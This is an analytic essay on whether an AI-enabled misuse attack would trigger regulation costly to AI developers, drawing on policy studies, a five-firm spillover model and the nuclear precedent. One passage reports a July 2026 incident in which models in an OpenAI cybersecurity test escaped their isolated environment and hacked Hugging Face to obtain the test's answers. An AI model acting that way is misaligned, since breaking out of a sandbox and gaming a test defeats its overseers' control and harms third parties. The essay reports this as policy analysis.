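# Regulatory backlash after an AI-enabled attack as a cost to AI developers

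## The claim that a misuse attack would bring a crackdown on AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. These models can write software, carry out long tasks and answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, abilities that would also help someone trying to black out a city or make a pathogen. A misuse catastrophe is mass death or the loss of essential services caused by people using an AI system as a tool. No attack has yet reached that scale. Many writers on AI policy expect that such an attack would provoke a regulatory backlash, meaning new legal restrictions on an industry in response to a harmful event. The restrictions might hurt every developer, including those whose models the attackers did not use.

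The claim involves five steps: attackers use an AI system to cause a catastrophe, investigators trace the attack to that system, the public blames the AI industry, governments act, and developers lose money or freedom to operate. The full sequence can be unlikely even if each step is likely. For example, if each of the four steps after the attack had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), an attack would lead to those losses for developers about 24 percent of the time.

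The attack may never happen, because safeguards hold or because the attackers lack materials and skill that no model can supply. If it does happen, tracing it to a model can be hard, because an attacker can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on private hardware where no company keeps a log. Under *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been debated, one commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. In this scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers or thieves. A year later the evidence that an AI did it is fairly convincing, but the story is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was.

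Even if an attack is clearly traced to AI, the public may direct its anger at the attacker, the intelligence service that missed the plot, or the utility that left its software unpatched. Governments may then stall or act too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI. New rules may also place little burden on the industry. One participant in the LessWrong thread who expected public fury also expected Congress to pass laws written by lobbyists' consultants.

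### What a crackdown could consist of

| Outcome | What happens | How it costs a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Governments legally halt training or release, for a fixed time or indefinitely | Chips and staff cost as much as before and produce nothing to sell |
| Licensing | A firm must get official permission before it trains, releases or operates a system | Approval takes time and money, and a refusal can strand a model the firm has already paid for |
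| Recall | Regulators order a developer to withdraw a released model | Sales of that model stop, and customers move to another |
| Wider liability | Courts or legislatures make developers pay for harm that users cause | The firm pays damages, legal fees and higher insurance premiums |
| Loss of social license | The public withdraws its informal acceptance of the industry | Projects such as data centers meet resistance even where they are legal |

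These outcomes need different amounts of political effort. Licensing requires a new approval process, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents as a way to control development before the most dangerous systems exist. Liability can grow without a new statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released an early internet worm in 1988, as evidence that courts apply tort, criminal and contract law where dedicated rules are missing. A deadlocked legislature would therefore not protect a developer from lawsuits. Recall is possible for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but not for copies of an open-weight model that other people already have.

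### Accidents and misuse

Much of the argument about backlash fails to distinguish accidents from misuse. In an accident, the operator is to blame for harm that nobody intended, as when a reactor crew loses control of the core or a company's own system causes damage. Misuse involves an attacker who deliberately uses the product to harm people.

An incident in July 2026 counts as an accident rather than misuse. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, models broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stressed in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) that no human had directed the intrusion. If a criminal had directed it, OpenAI could have blamed the criminal.

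Being able to blame the attacker helps a developer. Police have someone to pursue, and politicians can promise to punish the guilty without acting against the industry. But some of the blame returns to the company if reporters learn that the attacker used a well-known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse), or that employees had warned of exactly this. A misuse catastrophe probably produces a weaker case against the industry than an accident with the same death toll, and how much weaker depends on what the developer knew.

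### Why most disasters change little in law

For decades, political scientists have studied how disasters affect lawmaking. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three streams that run mostly independently: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which covers the party balance, interest groups and the national mood. Law can change when someone joins the three during a short window of opportunity. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and widely noticed harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, can open that window.

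Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely enough to include a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get.

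Public attention to an event often produces no new policy. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, stresses that an event doesn't create policy by itself. It needs what Kingdon called an accompaniment, an idea already in circulation. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 produced the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 by breaking a long deadlock in Congress. Where no such opening exists, defenders of the existing rules can wait until memory fades, the drawbacks of bold action become clear, and the chance for change passes.

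The facts of a disaster also don't determine how people interpret it. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and thin school budgets. Congress passed harsher penalties and money for school security, which were the measures it had the power and the votes to pass. Similarly, after September 11, national leaders framed the attacks as terrorism far more than as a failure of aviation security. After an attack with an AI-assisted bioweapon, people would likewise divide their attention among the model's safeguards, the laboratory supplier who filled the order and the border agency that let someone through.

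Two large datasets offer limited support for this. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the frequency and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries with changes in policy to reduce disaster risk. Most countries reported progress, but those with more or worse disasters did not generally report more of it. However, the governments assessed their own progress, and the finding may not apply to AI-enabled attacks because natural disasters have no manufacturer to regulate.

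Of these studies, the closest to the case of AI misuse is about mass shootings, in which an attacker also uses a manufacturer's legal product to harm people. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) tracked gun legislation in all fifty US states over twenty-five years, comparing states before and after a mass shooting with states that had none. A single shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state by about 15 percent the following year. It had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions, even under Democratic-controlled legislatures. The only significant change in enacted law was under Republican-controlled legislatures, where the number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled. The method cannot detect a national response, and the people classifying the laws disagreed about nearly half of them.

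### The quarrel over COVID-19

The LessWrong post opens with a view that its author ascribes to David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher. COVID-19 killed several million people, the reasoning goes, and governments came out of it treating pandemics as something to ignore, so an AI disaster would teach them just as little. (This is the post's paraphrase, and one reader objected that Chapman's tweet did not say exactly that.)

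The author argues that the backlash would depend on whether the public could blame a company or industry. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths, yet the regulation that followed made new American reactors prohibitively expensive. After a meltdown, people can blame a company and its industry, whereas a virus leaves them angry at dull institutional failures. If the media could blame a big technology firm for millions of deaths, the author expects "a near shutdown of AI research", with a long-term response closer to the one after 9/11 than to the one after COVID-19.

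The argument works well for accidents. The post's title refers to a lab that "causes" a disaster, and a supporter in the thread imagines a technology giant selling defective AI agents that kill large numbers of people. Without such an obvious culprit, the argument loses much of its force. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than the post suggests, since Birkland cites research finding that civilian nuclear power was politically finished in the United States by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident. Other commenters pointed out that a government can track uranium, whereas AI runs on chips that anyone can order and code that anyone can copy.

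In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares took the pandemic comparison further by looking at gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments came nowhere near a global ban, even though few people have a stake in the research and a pandemic had just shown what a virus can do. He expected AI to be harder still to restrain because of the enormous commercial interests behind it. Respondents listed cases in which governments had acted forcefully, including the responses to 9/11 and the Y2K computer bug, and one who had worked on British policy during the pandemic had found officials easy to influence.

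COVID-19 may be the wrong test because it only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues found that it was rare and harmful, but not sudden or confined to one place, and that officials knew of it before the public did. Some scholars still class it as a focusing event, as in the 2026 paper *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*. By the third quarter of 2020 Congress had enacted eleven laws in response, including a $2 trillion relief package. All of them dealt with the pandemic's effects rather than with preventing another one, perhaps partly because the study ended while the emergency was still going on.

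A cyberattack that shuts down a region's electricity would fit Birkland's definition well. An engineered pandemic could kill more people, but it would look much more like COVID-19, unfolding slowly, spreading across the world, and having a disputed origin. The worst attack might therefore be the one least clearly linked to any particular company, unless the attackers boasted or investigators recovered their conversations with a model.

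### Which way a shock would push

Rob Bensinger, commenting on the LessWrong post, called its title "too confident". Critics in the thread thought a disaster could slow or speed up AI development. One warned that Congress would regulate by its own criteria and might accidentally outlaw useful safety work. Another expected a crackdown to shut down the leading projects and leave AI development to later ones, abroad or in secret.

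*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this worry most directly to misuse. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI, the labs could answer that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build a better pandemic-defense AI. If the terrorist used a jailbreak, the labs could say that a smarter model would have detected it. The catastrophe would then bring developers new business. The supplement also allows for the opposite outcome, in which politicians push through a ban they already wanted. This is the same idea as Kingdon's accompaniment.

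CNAS had warned a different audience of a backlash in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary that Just Security published in full. It argued that one large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public acceptance of AI and lead to rules strict enough to stall American innovation. It proposed modest remedies: government testing of advanced models, a central system for reporting incidents, and response plans agreed with industry in advance. The Trump administration was then drafting a plan to extend American dominance in AI, and CNAS presented safety work as a way to protect that goal.

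The LessWrong author, who has some sympathy for people hoping that a limited disaster would buy time, and CNAS, which fears a slowdown, predict much the same reaction to a disaster. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the example of nuclear power, whose disasters were accidents. CNAS's own examples for AI include hackers exploiting flaws in AI-written code and novices building bioweapons, and in both cases an attacker would share the blame.

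### Why the size of the cost matters

A developer that expects a catastrophe to wreck its own business has a selfish reason to prevent one. The strength of that reason depends on how likely a backlash is and how much it would cost the firm. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, backlash follows a catastrophe 24 percent of the time, and backlash would cost the firm $100 billion. The safeguard would then save the firm $240 million in expected backlash costs. If backlash were half as likely, the saving would be half as large.

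The relevant harm to developers is the harm that would not have happened without the attack. *Warning shots: a theory*, a 2026 post, argues that governments may restrict AI without any catastrophe, because job losses turn voters against it or because politicians realize that their own lives are at risk. If so, an attack might only bring forward rules that developers would have faced anyway, and preventing it would benefit them less.

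A large loss can also fail to change behavior. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build advanced AI in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster causes the same loss, *D*, to leader and follower. Each firm compares the payoffs from leading and following, and *D* cancels out because it is the same in both. A "Chernobyl moment" that only raises everyone's estimate of *D* therefore doesn't change the race, or speeds it up if each firm trusts its own system more than its rival's. The shock slows the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance through liability. A moratorium on all developers has a similar weakness as a deterrent, because a firm that spends heavily on its own safeguards can still be shut down after an attacker uses a competitor's model.

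## How one developer's carelessness becomes a cost for all: the theory

A spillover is a gain or loss that one firm's conduct causes for other firms in its industry. The losses a careful developer suffers because of a competitor's failure are an example. A firm that ignores the losses it may cause others will spend too little on preventing them. A small model shows how large the shortfall can be and which firms cause most of it.

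### Five developers and one backlash

Suppose developer *i* spends xᵢ a year on safeguards against misuse. Its yearly chance of enabling a catastrophe is pᵢ(xᵢ), which falls as spending rises. After a catastrophe, the backlash costs the firm Lᵢ, regardless of whose model the attackers used. If they used its own model, it loses a further Dᵢ through lawsuits, departing customers and penalties aimed at it alone. (In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, *D* stood for a loss that every firm shared. Here the shared loss is *L*.) The firm's expected cost for the year is:

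xᵢ + pᵢ(xᵢ) × (Lᵢ + Dᵢ) + Lᵢ × (the sum of all other firms' risks)

The firm controls only the first two terms. It does best by spending until one more dollar on safeguards saves exactly one dollar of its own expected losses:

−pᵢ′(xᵢ) × (Lᵢ + Dᵢ) = 1

Here −pᵢ′(xᵢ) is the rate at which the risk falls as spending rises. If the firms instead agreed to minimize their combined costs, each would count the backlash losses of all of them:

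−pᵢ′(xᵢ) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + Dᵢ) = 1

This example uses invented numbers, with all amounts in billions of dollars. Five equal firms each have *L* = 100, *D* = 50 and a yearly risk of p = 0.02e^(−x). A firm that spends nothing has a 2 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe each year, and each extra billion removes 63 percent of the remaining risk. *L* is an average over everything that might follow a catastrophe, so a backlash that costs 400 and follows one catastrophe in four gives *L* = 100.

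| Loss the firm counts | Who would count this much | Yearly spending | Yearly risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A small firm with *L* = *D* = 5 | 0 | 2% |
| 50 | A firm at the break-even point | 0 | 2% |
| 100 | A large firm if the attacker takes all the extra blame (*D* = 0) | ln 2 = 0.69 | 1% |
| 150 | A large firm acting alone | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0.67% |
| 550 | A large firm that counts all five firms' losses | ln 11 = 2.40 | 0.18% |

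If each of the five firms acts alone, there is about a 3.3 percent chance each year that one of them enables a catastrophe. They would cut this to 0.9 percent by acting together. Each firm would raise its spending on safeguards from 1.10 to 2.40 a year, but its total expected cost would fall from 4.8 to 3.4. Yet no firm has a reason to do this alone, because it would spend 1.30 more and save itself only 0.73, while its four rivals would together save 1.94.

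If the small firm from the table replaces one of the five, each dollar it puts into safeguards saves it at most 20 cents, so it spends nothing and keeps its 2 percent risk. That risk costs each careful firm an expected 2 a year, compared with about 1 from its own failures. The small firm accounts for over 40 percent of the industry's risk. The group as a whole would be best off if the small firm spent about 2.1 a year on safeguards, but a company with 10 at stake won't pay that to protect its competitors.

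The model simplifies a great deal. It adds the firms' risks together, which is accurate only when they are small, and allows at most one backlash a year. It also assumes that firms know their own risks and care only about average losses, that safeguards don't help sell the product, and that an attacker turned away by one firm gives up. Finally, it counts only losses to developers. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of harm to the public, the best spending level for everyone would be 3.43 per firm, well above what even a perfectly cooperative industry would choose.

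### Why blameless firms pay

The model assumes that *L* is large, which needs explaining because governments and customers could in principle punish only the culprit. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) offers an economic explanation. Outsiders see each member's past conduct imperfectly, so they judge each member partly by the group's record. They would learn nothing more from that record if they saw each member's conduct perfectly, and no member would gain from behaving well if they saw none of it.

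Tirole's main example is corruption. Employers give the most valuable work only to people they trust not to cheat. If cheating becomes unusually profitable for a single period, people who cheat damage their records and then have less to gain from honesty. Employers can't tell newcomers from the old cheats, so they grow suspicious of everyone, and newcomers who expect distrust anyway start cheating too. In Tirole's model, the society can stay corrupt long after the original offenders have gone. A brief crackdown doesn't repair the damage, because recovery takes several clean periods in a row. Tirole offers this as a suggestive example rather than a general result. An AI lab founded after a misuse catastrophe might likewise earn little trust even with excellent safeguards.

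Tirole wrote about individuals and the groups they belong to, and management scholars extended the idea to whole industries. According to *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that firms share a "reputation commons". The term compares an industry's good name to a shared pasture, which each herder has reason to overgraze. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, an executive at the oil company Amoco complained that the public had "painted" his firm "with the same brush" as Exxon.

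Confusion about who did what is only part of the explanation. Barnett and King point out that regulators may also treat all firms alike because a common policy is easier to administer and harder to corrupt. When the US government could not tell which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer a fee to fund the Superfund cleanup. For AI developers, uniform regulation matters more than ordinary reputation. A lab with a superb safety record might keep its customers' trust and still have to obey a moratorium on all large models. Better public information about safeguards would shift losses from *L* to *D* only to the extent that lawmakers were willing to distinguish between firms.

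### How carelessness spreads

In the five-firm example, a rival's carelessness costs a firm money without changing how much the firm should spend on precautions. A rival's carelessness can also weaken the firm's own reason to take care. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows this with airlines that must decide whether to screen baggage. A bomb can arrive in a bag that the airline checked in itself or in one transferred from another airline, but the airline screens only the bags it checked in. Screening is therefore worth less to the airline if a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway.

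In one worked example, an airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20 percent chance of losing a plane to one of its own. A partner that doesn't screen adds a 10 percent chance of losing the plane to a transferred bag. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the partner screens, the airline pays 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200, so it screens too. If the partner doesn't, the airline's expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without, so it doesn't screen either. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen or for neither to, because neither gains by changing its choice alone, but both are better off paying 185 than facing an expected loss of 280. Both outcomes are stable only when screening costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, each airline screens whatever its partner does, and above 200, neither does.

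A backlash against AI resembles Kunreuther and Heal's computer network example more than their airline example. A virus that enters through one machine can damage every other machine, much as a crackdown can hit every developer, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one's own shrinks toward zero.

Whether AI developers are discouraged this much depends on how likely their rivals are to provoke a backlash. In the five-firm example, the four rivals together have less than a 3 percent chance of provoking one in any one year, which hardly affects the value of a firm's own care. Over ten years their chance is about 23 percent, or 33 percent if one of the four is the small firm that spends nothing. Preventing a backlash in the tenth year is therefore worth less, because there may already have been one. A developer that is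 sure somebody else will soon cause the disaster can ignore *L* almost entirely and consider only *D*.

Attackers also choose their targets, so better security at one airline raises the danger to others. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) discusses the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103. The bombers sent the bomb in a bag from Malta, presumably because security there was weak, and it exploded after airport staff in London had transferred the bag to a Pan Am plane. Attackers can switch targets far more easily with AI, because if one chatbot refuses to help, they can try another within minutes.

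Suppose half the attackers stopped by a firm's safeguards go on to succeed with a rival's model. The firm's spending still protects it from *D*, but from only half of *L*. It now counts a loss of 100, spends 0.69 and accepts a 1 percent risk. If all the stopped attackers succeed elsewhere, the firm counts only *D* = 50, because safeguards would keep it from being publicly linked to an attack but would not change the chance of a crackdown. It then spends nothing.

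When attackers are this mobile, safety is close to what Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called a weakest-link good, where everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. A sea wall, for instance, protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, which studies the European chlorine industry, argues that an industry's reputation increasingly works this way too.

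Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people free-rode least on weakest-link goods. Free-riding means enjoying what others contribute without contributing. With a weakest-link good, someone who lowers the minimum contribution also gets less of the good herself. But this restrains the weakest member only if that member values the good, and the small firm in the example has little to lose.

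People free-rode most on best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts. Research into safeguards has some of this character, because a method that one lab publishes can protect every lab's models. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects developers to do too little exploratory safety research for much the same reason: one firm pays the cost up front and its rivals share the benefit. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and favors a form of compulsory insurance.)

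Heal and Kunreuther show that when firms differ in their costs and risks, one firm's decision to invest in precautions can also make investing worthwhile for a second firm, and then for a third. The firm whose investment most influences the others is sometimes the one that had endangered them most, but in AI that firm may be the hardest to persuade.

### Who has the least to lose

Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might do. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the idea to startups that sell automated legal help, citing the economist Steven Shavell's point that a judgment-proof firm will disregard any liability beyond its assets. These startups can serve thousands of users cheaply, so a systematic error could do damage worth many times their assets. Bankruptcy likewise caps what a backlash can cost a startup,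 because one worth $5 billion cannot lose $100 billion to a moratorium.

Trout asked which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Using figures from mid-2025, he judged that large companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet could easily pay, while smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic would survive only if their investors were willing to keep funding them. Anthropic's revenue has multiplied since then, so the risk of bankruptcy now applies more to the smaller companies.

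One complication is that safety is cheap for a nearly insolvent firm, because the money it spends would otherwise have gone to its victims. In principle, the firm could even spend too much on safety. Trout, following Shavell, thinks this matters little for very unlikely disasters.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout stressed that a firm's solvency limits its liability in practice. By 2025 he no longer considered this the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Startups fear falling behind more than a remote catastrophe, and Trout suspects that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is also the one that most underestimates the danger.

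The model supports his point. Even a large firm with 150 at stake will spend nothing, just like the small firm, if it is overconfident and believes that its risk without safeguards is 0.5 percent rather than 2 percent.

Foreign developers may lose nothing from a crackdown, or even profit from it. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a study of American brewing which found that prohibition in one state led to more breweries in neighboring states. But when too many of the surrounding states banned alcohol, the number of local breweries fell, because the whole trade had lost legitimacy. An American moratorium could similarly send customers to developers in China or Europe, unless governments there did the same or the US government blocked foreign models. In the model, a foreign firm that expected to gain 20 from the crackdown and lose 50 as the culprit would face a net loss of only 30, too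 little to justify any spending.

Publishers of open-weight models have weak incentives for other reasons. Attacks that use their models are hard to trace, which reduces *D*. Safeguards also accomplish less, because users can retrain the model to remove them. In the example, if spending reduced a publisher's risk less than a third as fast as it does for other firms, even a publisher with 150 at stake would spend nothing. However, legislators might respond to an attack by banning only the release of model weights, and a company whose business depends on releasing them would then have the most to lose.

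### When a crackdown helps the survivors

So far *L* has included only losses, but new rules can also benefit established companies. A licensing system costs them money but also keeps newcomers out. If that protection were worth 60 to a large firm, its *L* would fall from 100 to 40. It would then spend 0.59 on safeguards instead of 1.10, and its yearly risk of enabling a catastrophe would rise from 0.67 to 1.1 percent.

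Large firms could gain even more from rules that arrive before a catastrophe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum safety level for each firm. If a government required every firm in the example to spend 2.40 a year on safeguards, the small firm, with only 10 at stake, might well close. Each of the four large firms' expected yearly cost would then fall from 6.1 to 3.2, before counting any customers it gained. A large developer that asks for regulation may want safety, fewer competitors, or both.

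A freeze on training new models would preserve the leader's position if existing models stayed on sale, but a halt to sales would hurt the leader most. Large developers do not always welcome rules. Trout cites a 2023 report in *TIME* that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI legislation, which suggests that the company expected the provisions it opposed to hurt it more than its rivals.

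Careful firms may also pick up a disgraced rival's customers, which strengthens the incentive to take care because every customer who leaves adds to the culprit's *D*. In the five-firm example, though, this effect would have to be very large. A culprit would need to lose 400 in business to its competitors before self-interest alone produced the level of care that is best for the industry. Trout notes that where products are easy to substitute, competition for customers can even make firms too careful. He thinks competition encourages care much more effectively for everyday faults than for rare disasters. Customers can check how often a chatbot makes things up, but they cannot easily tell which company's chatbot is less likely to help someone build a weapon.

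*The Economics of Collective Brands* argues that sharing a reputation can sometimes improve quality, because small firms may invest more if they sell under a common name. Buyers see too little of any one small firm to reward it for good work, but they see enough of the group. This effect depends on buyers getting frequent evidence of quality, as they do with wine or fruit. Customers of AI developers can infer very little from years without a catastrophe, since the developers may have been either careful or lucky.

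Governments might rescue the industry instead of punishing it. Trout observes that the more essential AI seems to the economy and national security, the more a developer can expect emergency help, cheap loans or contracts after a disaster. He adds that bailout and backlash are to some extent alternatives, so a company that expects a bailout has less reason to fear a backlash.

### Avoiding the blame instead of the attack

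A backlash requires a public that knows what happened and a government willing to act. A developer can try to weaken either condition without making a catastrophe less likely. If each dollar of lobbying reduced a firm's expected losses after an attack twice as fast as a dollar of safeguards reduced the chance of one, a large firm in the example would spend 0.90 on lobbying and nothing on safeguards. Its risk of enabling a catastrophe would stay at 2 percent, and greater fear of a backlash would only lead it to lobby more.

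Concealment has the same appeal, and a shared reputation gives innocent firms a reason to take part. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer of its equipment, and the case began to reveal damaging facts about both companies. Trout recounts that they abruptly settled under pressure from the owners of other nuclear plants, who wanted no more bad publicity. Because the public judged all the plant owners together, the others had more to gain from silence than from the exposure of a careless competitor.

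Research on cybersecurity, where the harm usually comes from an attacker, supports the same conclusion. Trout cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers help companies limit their liability by hiring lawyers who hide damning information, and that this increases the risk of harm. An AI developer that hid how attackers had defeated its safeguards would similarly leave other developers open to the same jailbreak. Hiding evidence can also backfire badly, because if the company is caught, the public can blame it as well as the attacker.

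A developer that searches thoroughly for misuse creates a record of what it knew. If that record would count against the developer after an attack, it has some reason not to search. Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing the model. He blames competition, which is the simpler explanation, but a company that preferred not to know would behave in much the same way.

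## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The five-firm model used an invented number for the loss that a backlash imposes on every firm. Civil nuclear power, the precedent that writers on AI cite most often, may provide a real one. Its three big accidents, in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, left decades of records on orders, costs, elections and closures. On the evidence, the accidents played a smaller part in nuclear power's decline than in the popular story, which is that Three Mile Island ended it in America and Chernobyl ended it in much of Europe. Some operators still lost a lot of money because of a failure at somebody else's plant.

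### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, but the control room instruments showed it as closed. Operators thought the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable health effects.

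The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to the Three Mile Island accident by suspending new operating licenses. According to the NRC's official history, this "licensing pause" ended in February 1980 for loading fuel and testing at low power. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, the agency issued its first full-power license since the pause began. It licensed over 40 more reactors in the next nine years. The moratorium was mild for an industry whose plants took at least five years to build.

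After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed lasting new requirements on nuclear plants. It tightened operator training, testing and licensing, and demanded better piping, pumps, valves and automatic shutdown systems. It put at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and inspection hours had doubled by the early 1980s. It also opened an office to study reports from working plants, because similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere before the accident and nobody had passed the information on. These changes also affected companies that had never damaged a reactor. The industry created its own peer-inspection body as well.

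One of the new rules gave opponents a way to stop a finished plant. Every utility now needed a plan for evacuating people within ten miles, and the NRC could not force state or local governments to help. New York refused to take part in planning for Shoreham, a plant on Long Island, arguing that nobody could evacuate the island in time. The NRC granted Shoreham a low-power license anyway, but the plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, eventually agreed, in return for concessions from the state, never to operate it. The company had lost its social license even though it had not had an accident and the NRC had not turned it down.

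### A decline that began before the accident

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) examined all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 in *Three Mile Island*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and found that 40 percent came before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011) had already published more of the data in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. The last order came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

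This happened largely because utilities had planned for demand that never came. Electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year through the 1960s, fast enough to double every decade. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth fell to about 3 percent. Utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. By 1975 they had 35 percent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 percent or above through 1984.

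Interest rates also reached about 20 percent around 1980, which was ruinous for plants that earn nothing until they open. Builders had made things worse by starting work with as little as a tenth of the design finished. A 1978 law opened the power market to independent generators, so investors rather than captive customers increasingly bore the risk of overruns.

Three Mile Island may still have contributed to the decline, because 60 percent of the cancellations came after the accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. They start from an ambition to have 1,000 plants by 2000, but that goal was already out of reach by 1978, when orders had nearly ceased.

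The Three Mile Island accident could still have prevented a recovery in orders. Interest rates fell during the 1980s, but utilities did not order new plants. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, a trade body's account, attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and to the frequent delays of the 1970s and 1980s. Some of those delays came from the new safety rules, so the accident may have discouraged later orders by making construction slower and more expensive.

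### The dispute over construction costs

Researchers disagree about how much more expensive reactors became to build after Three Mile Island. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, meaning what each would have cost if it had been built in one night and incurred no interest. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, highlights their finding that American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

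Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, objected that overnight cost, which excludes interest, has no economic meaning for projects that take a decade. If a utility borrows at 10 percent and spends evenly throughout construction, stretching the work from 5 years to 11 adds about 40 percent to the final bill, even if the overnight cost doesn't change.

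The critics' method therefore makes the accident look more expensive, and they accept that it raised costs through both regulation and longer financing. But they object to treating it as the cause of the industry's decline. They also distrust the evidence that cost trends were better abroad. South Korea was the only country in the study where costs fell in the modern era, and those figures came from its own nuclear utility, without an independent audit.

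The accident cannot account for all of the 2.8-fold difference, because costs were already rising steeply. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that costs rose by 190 percent, nearly tripling, over the 48 reactors that utilities started from 1967 onward and finished before the accident. Later plants would probably have cost more than the earlier median even without the accident.

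Regulation was also expanding. Touran (2020), a nuclear engineer, counts 4 official guides and positions in 1970 and 304 in 1978. He reports that retrofits later added about 28 percent to the capital cost of an average plant, and that only 12 percent of this retrofit spending was related to Three Mile Island. Retrofits related to the accident therefore added between 3 and 4 percent to a plant's capital cost. Delays and redesign at unfinished plants would add to that.

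*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses five decades of American data to break down the rise in plant costs. Indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Repeating an existing design cost more than building it the first time, the reverse of what happens in most manufacturing. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells that hold radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that rise. The breakdown cannot fully separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management, because inspections and changing rules also create work for supervisors.

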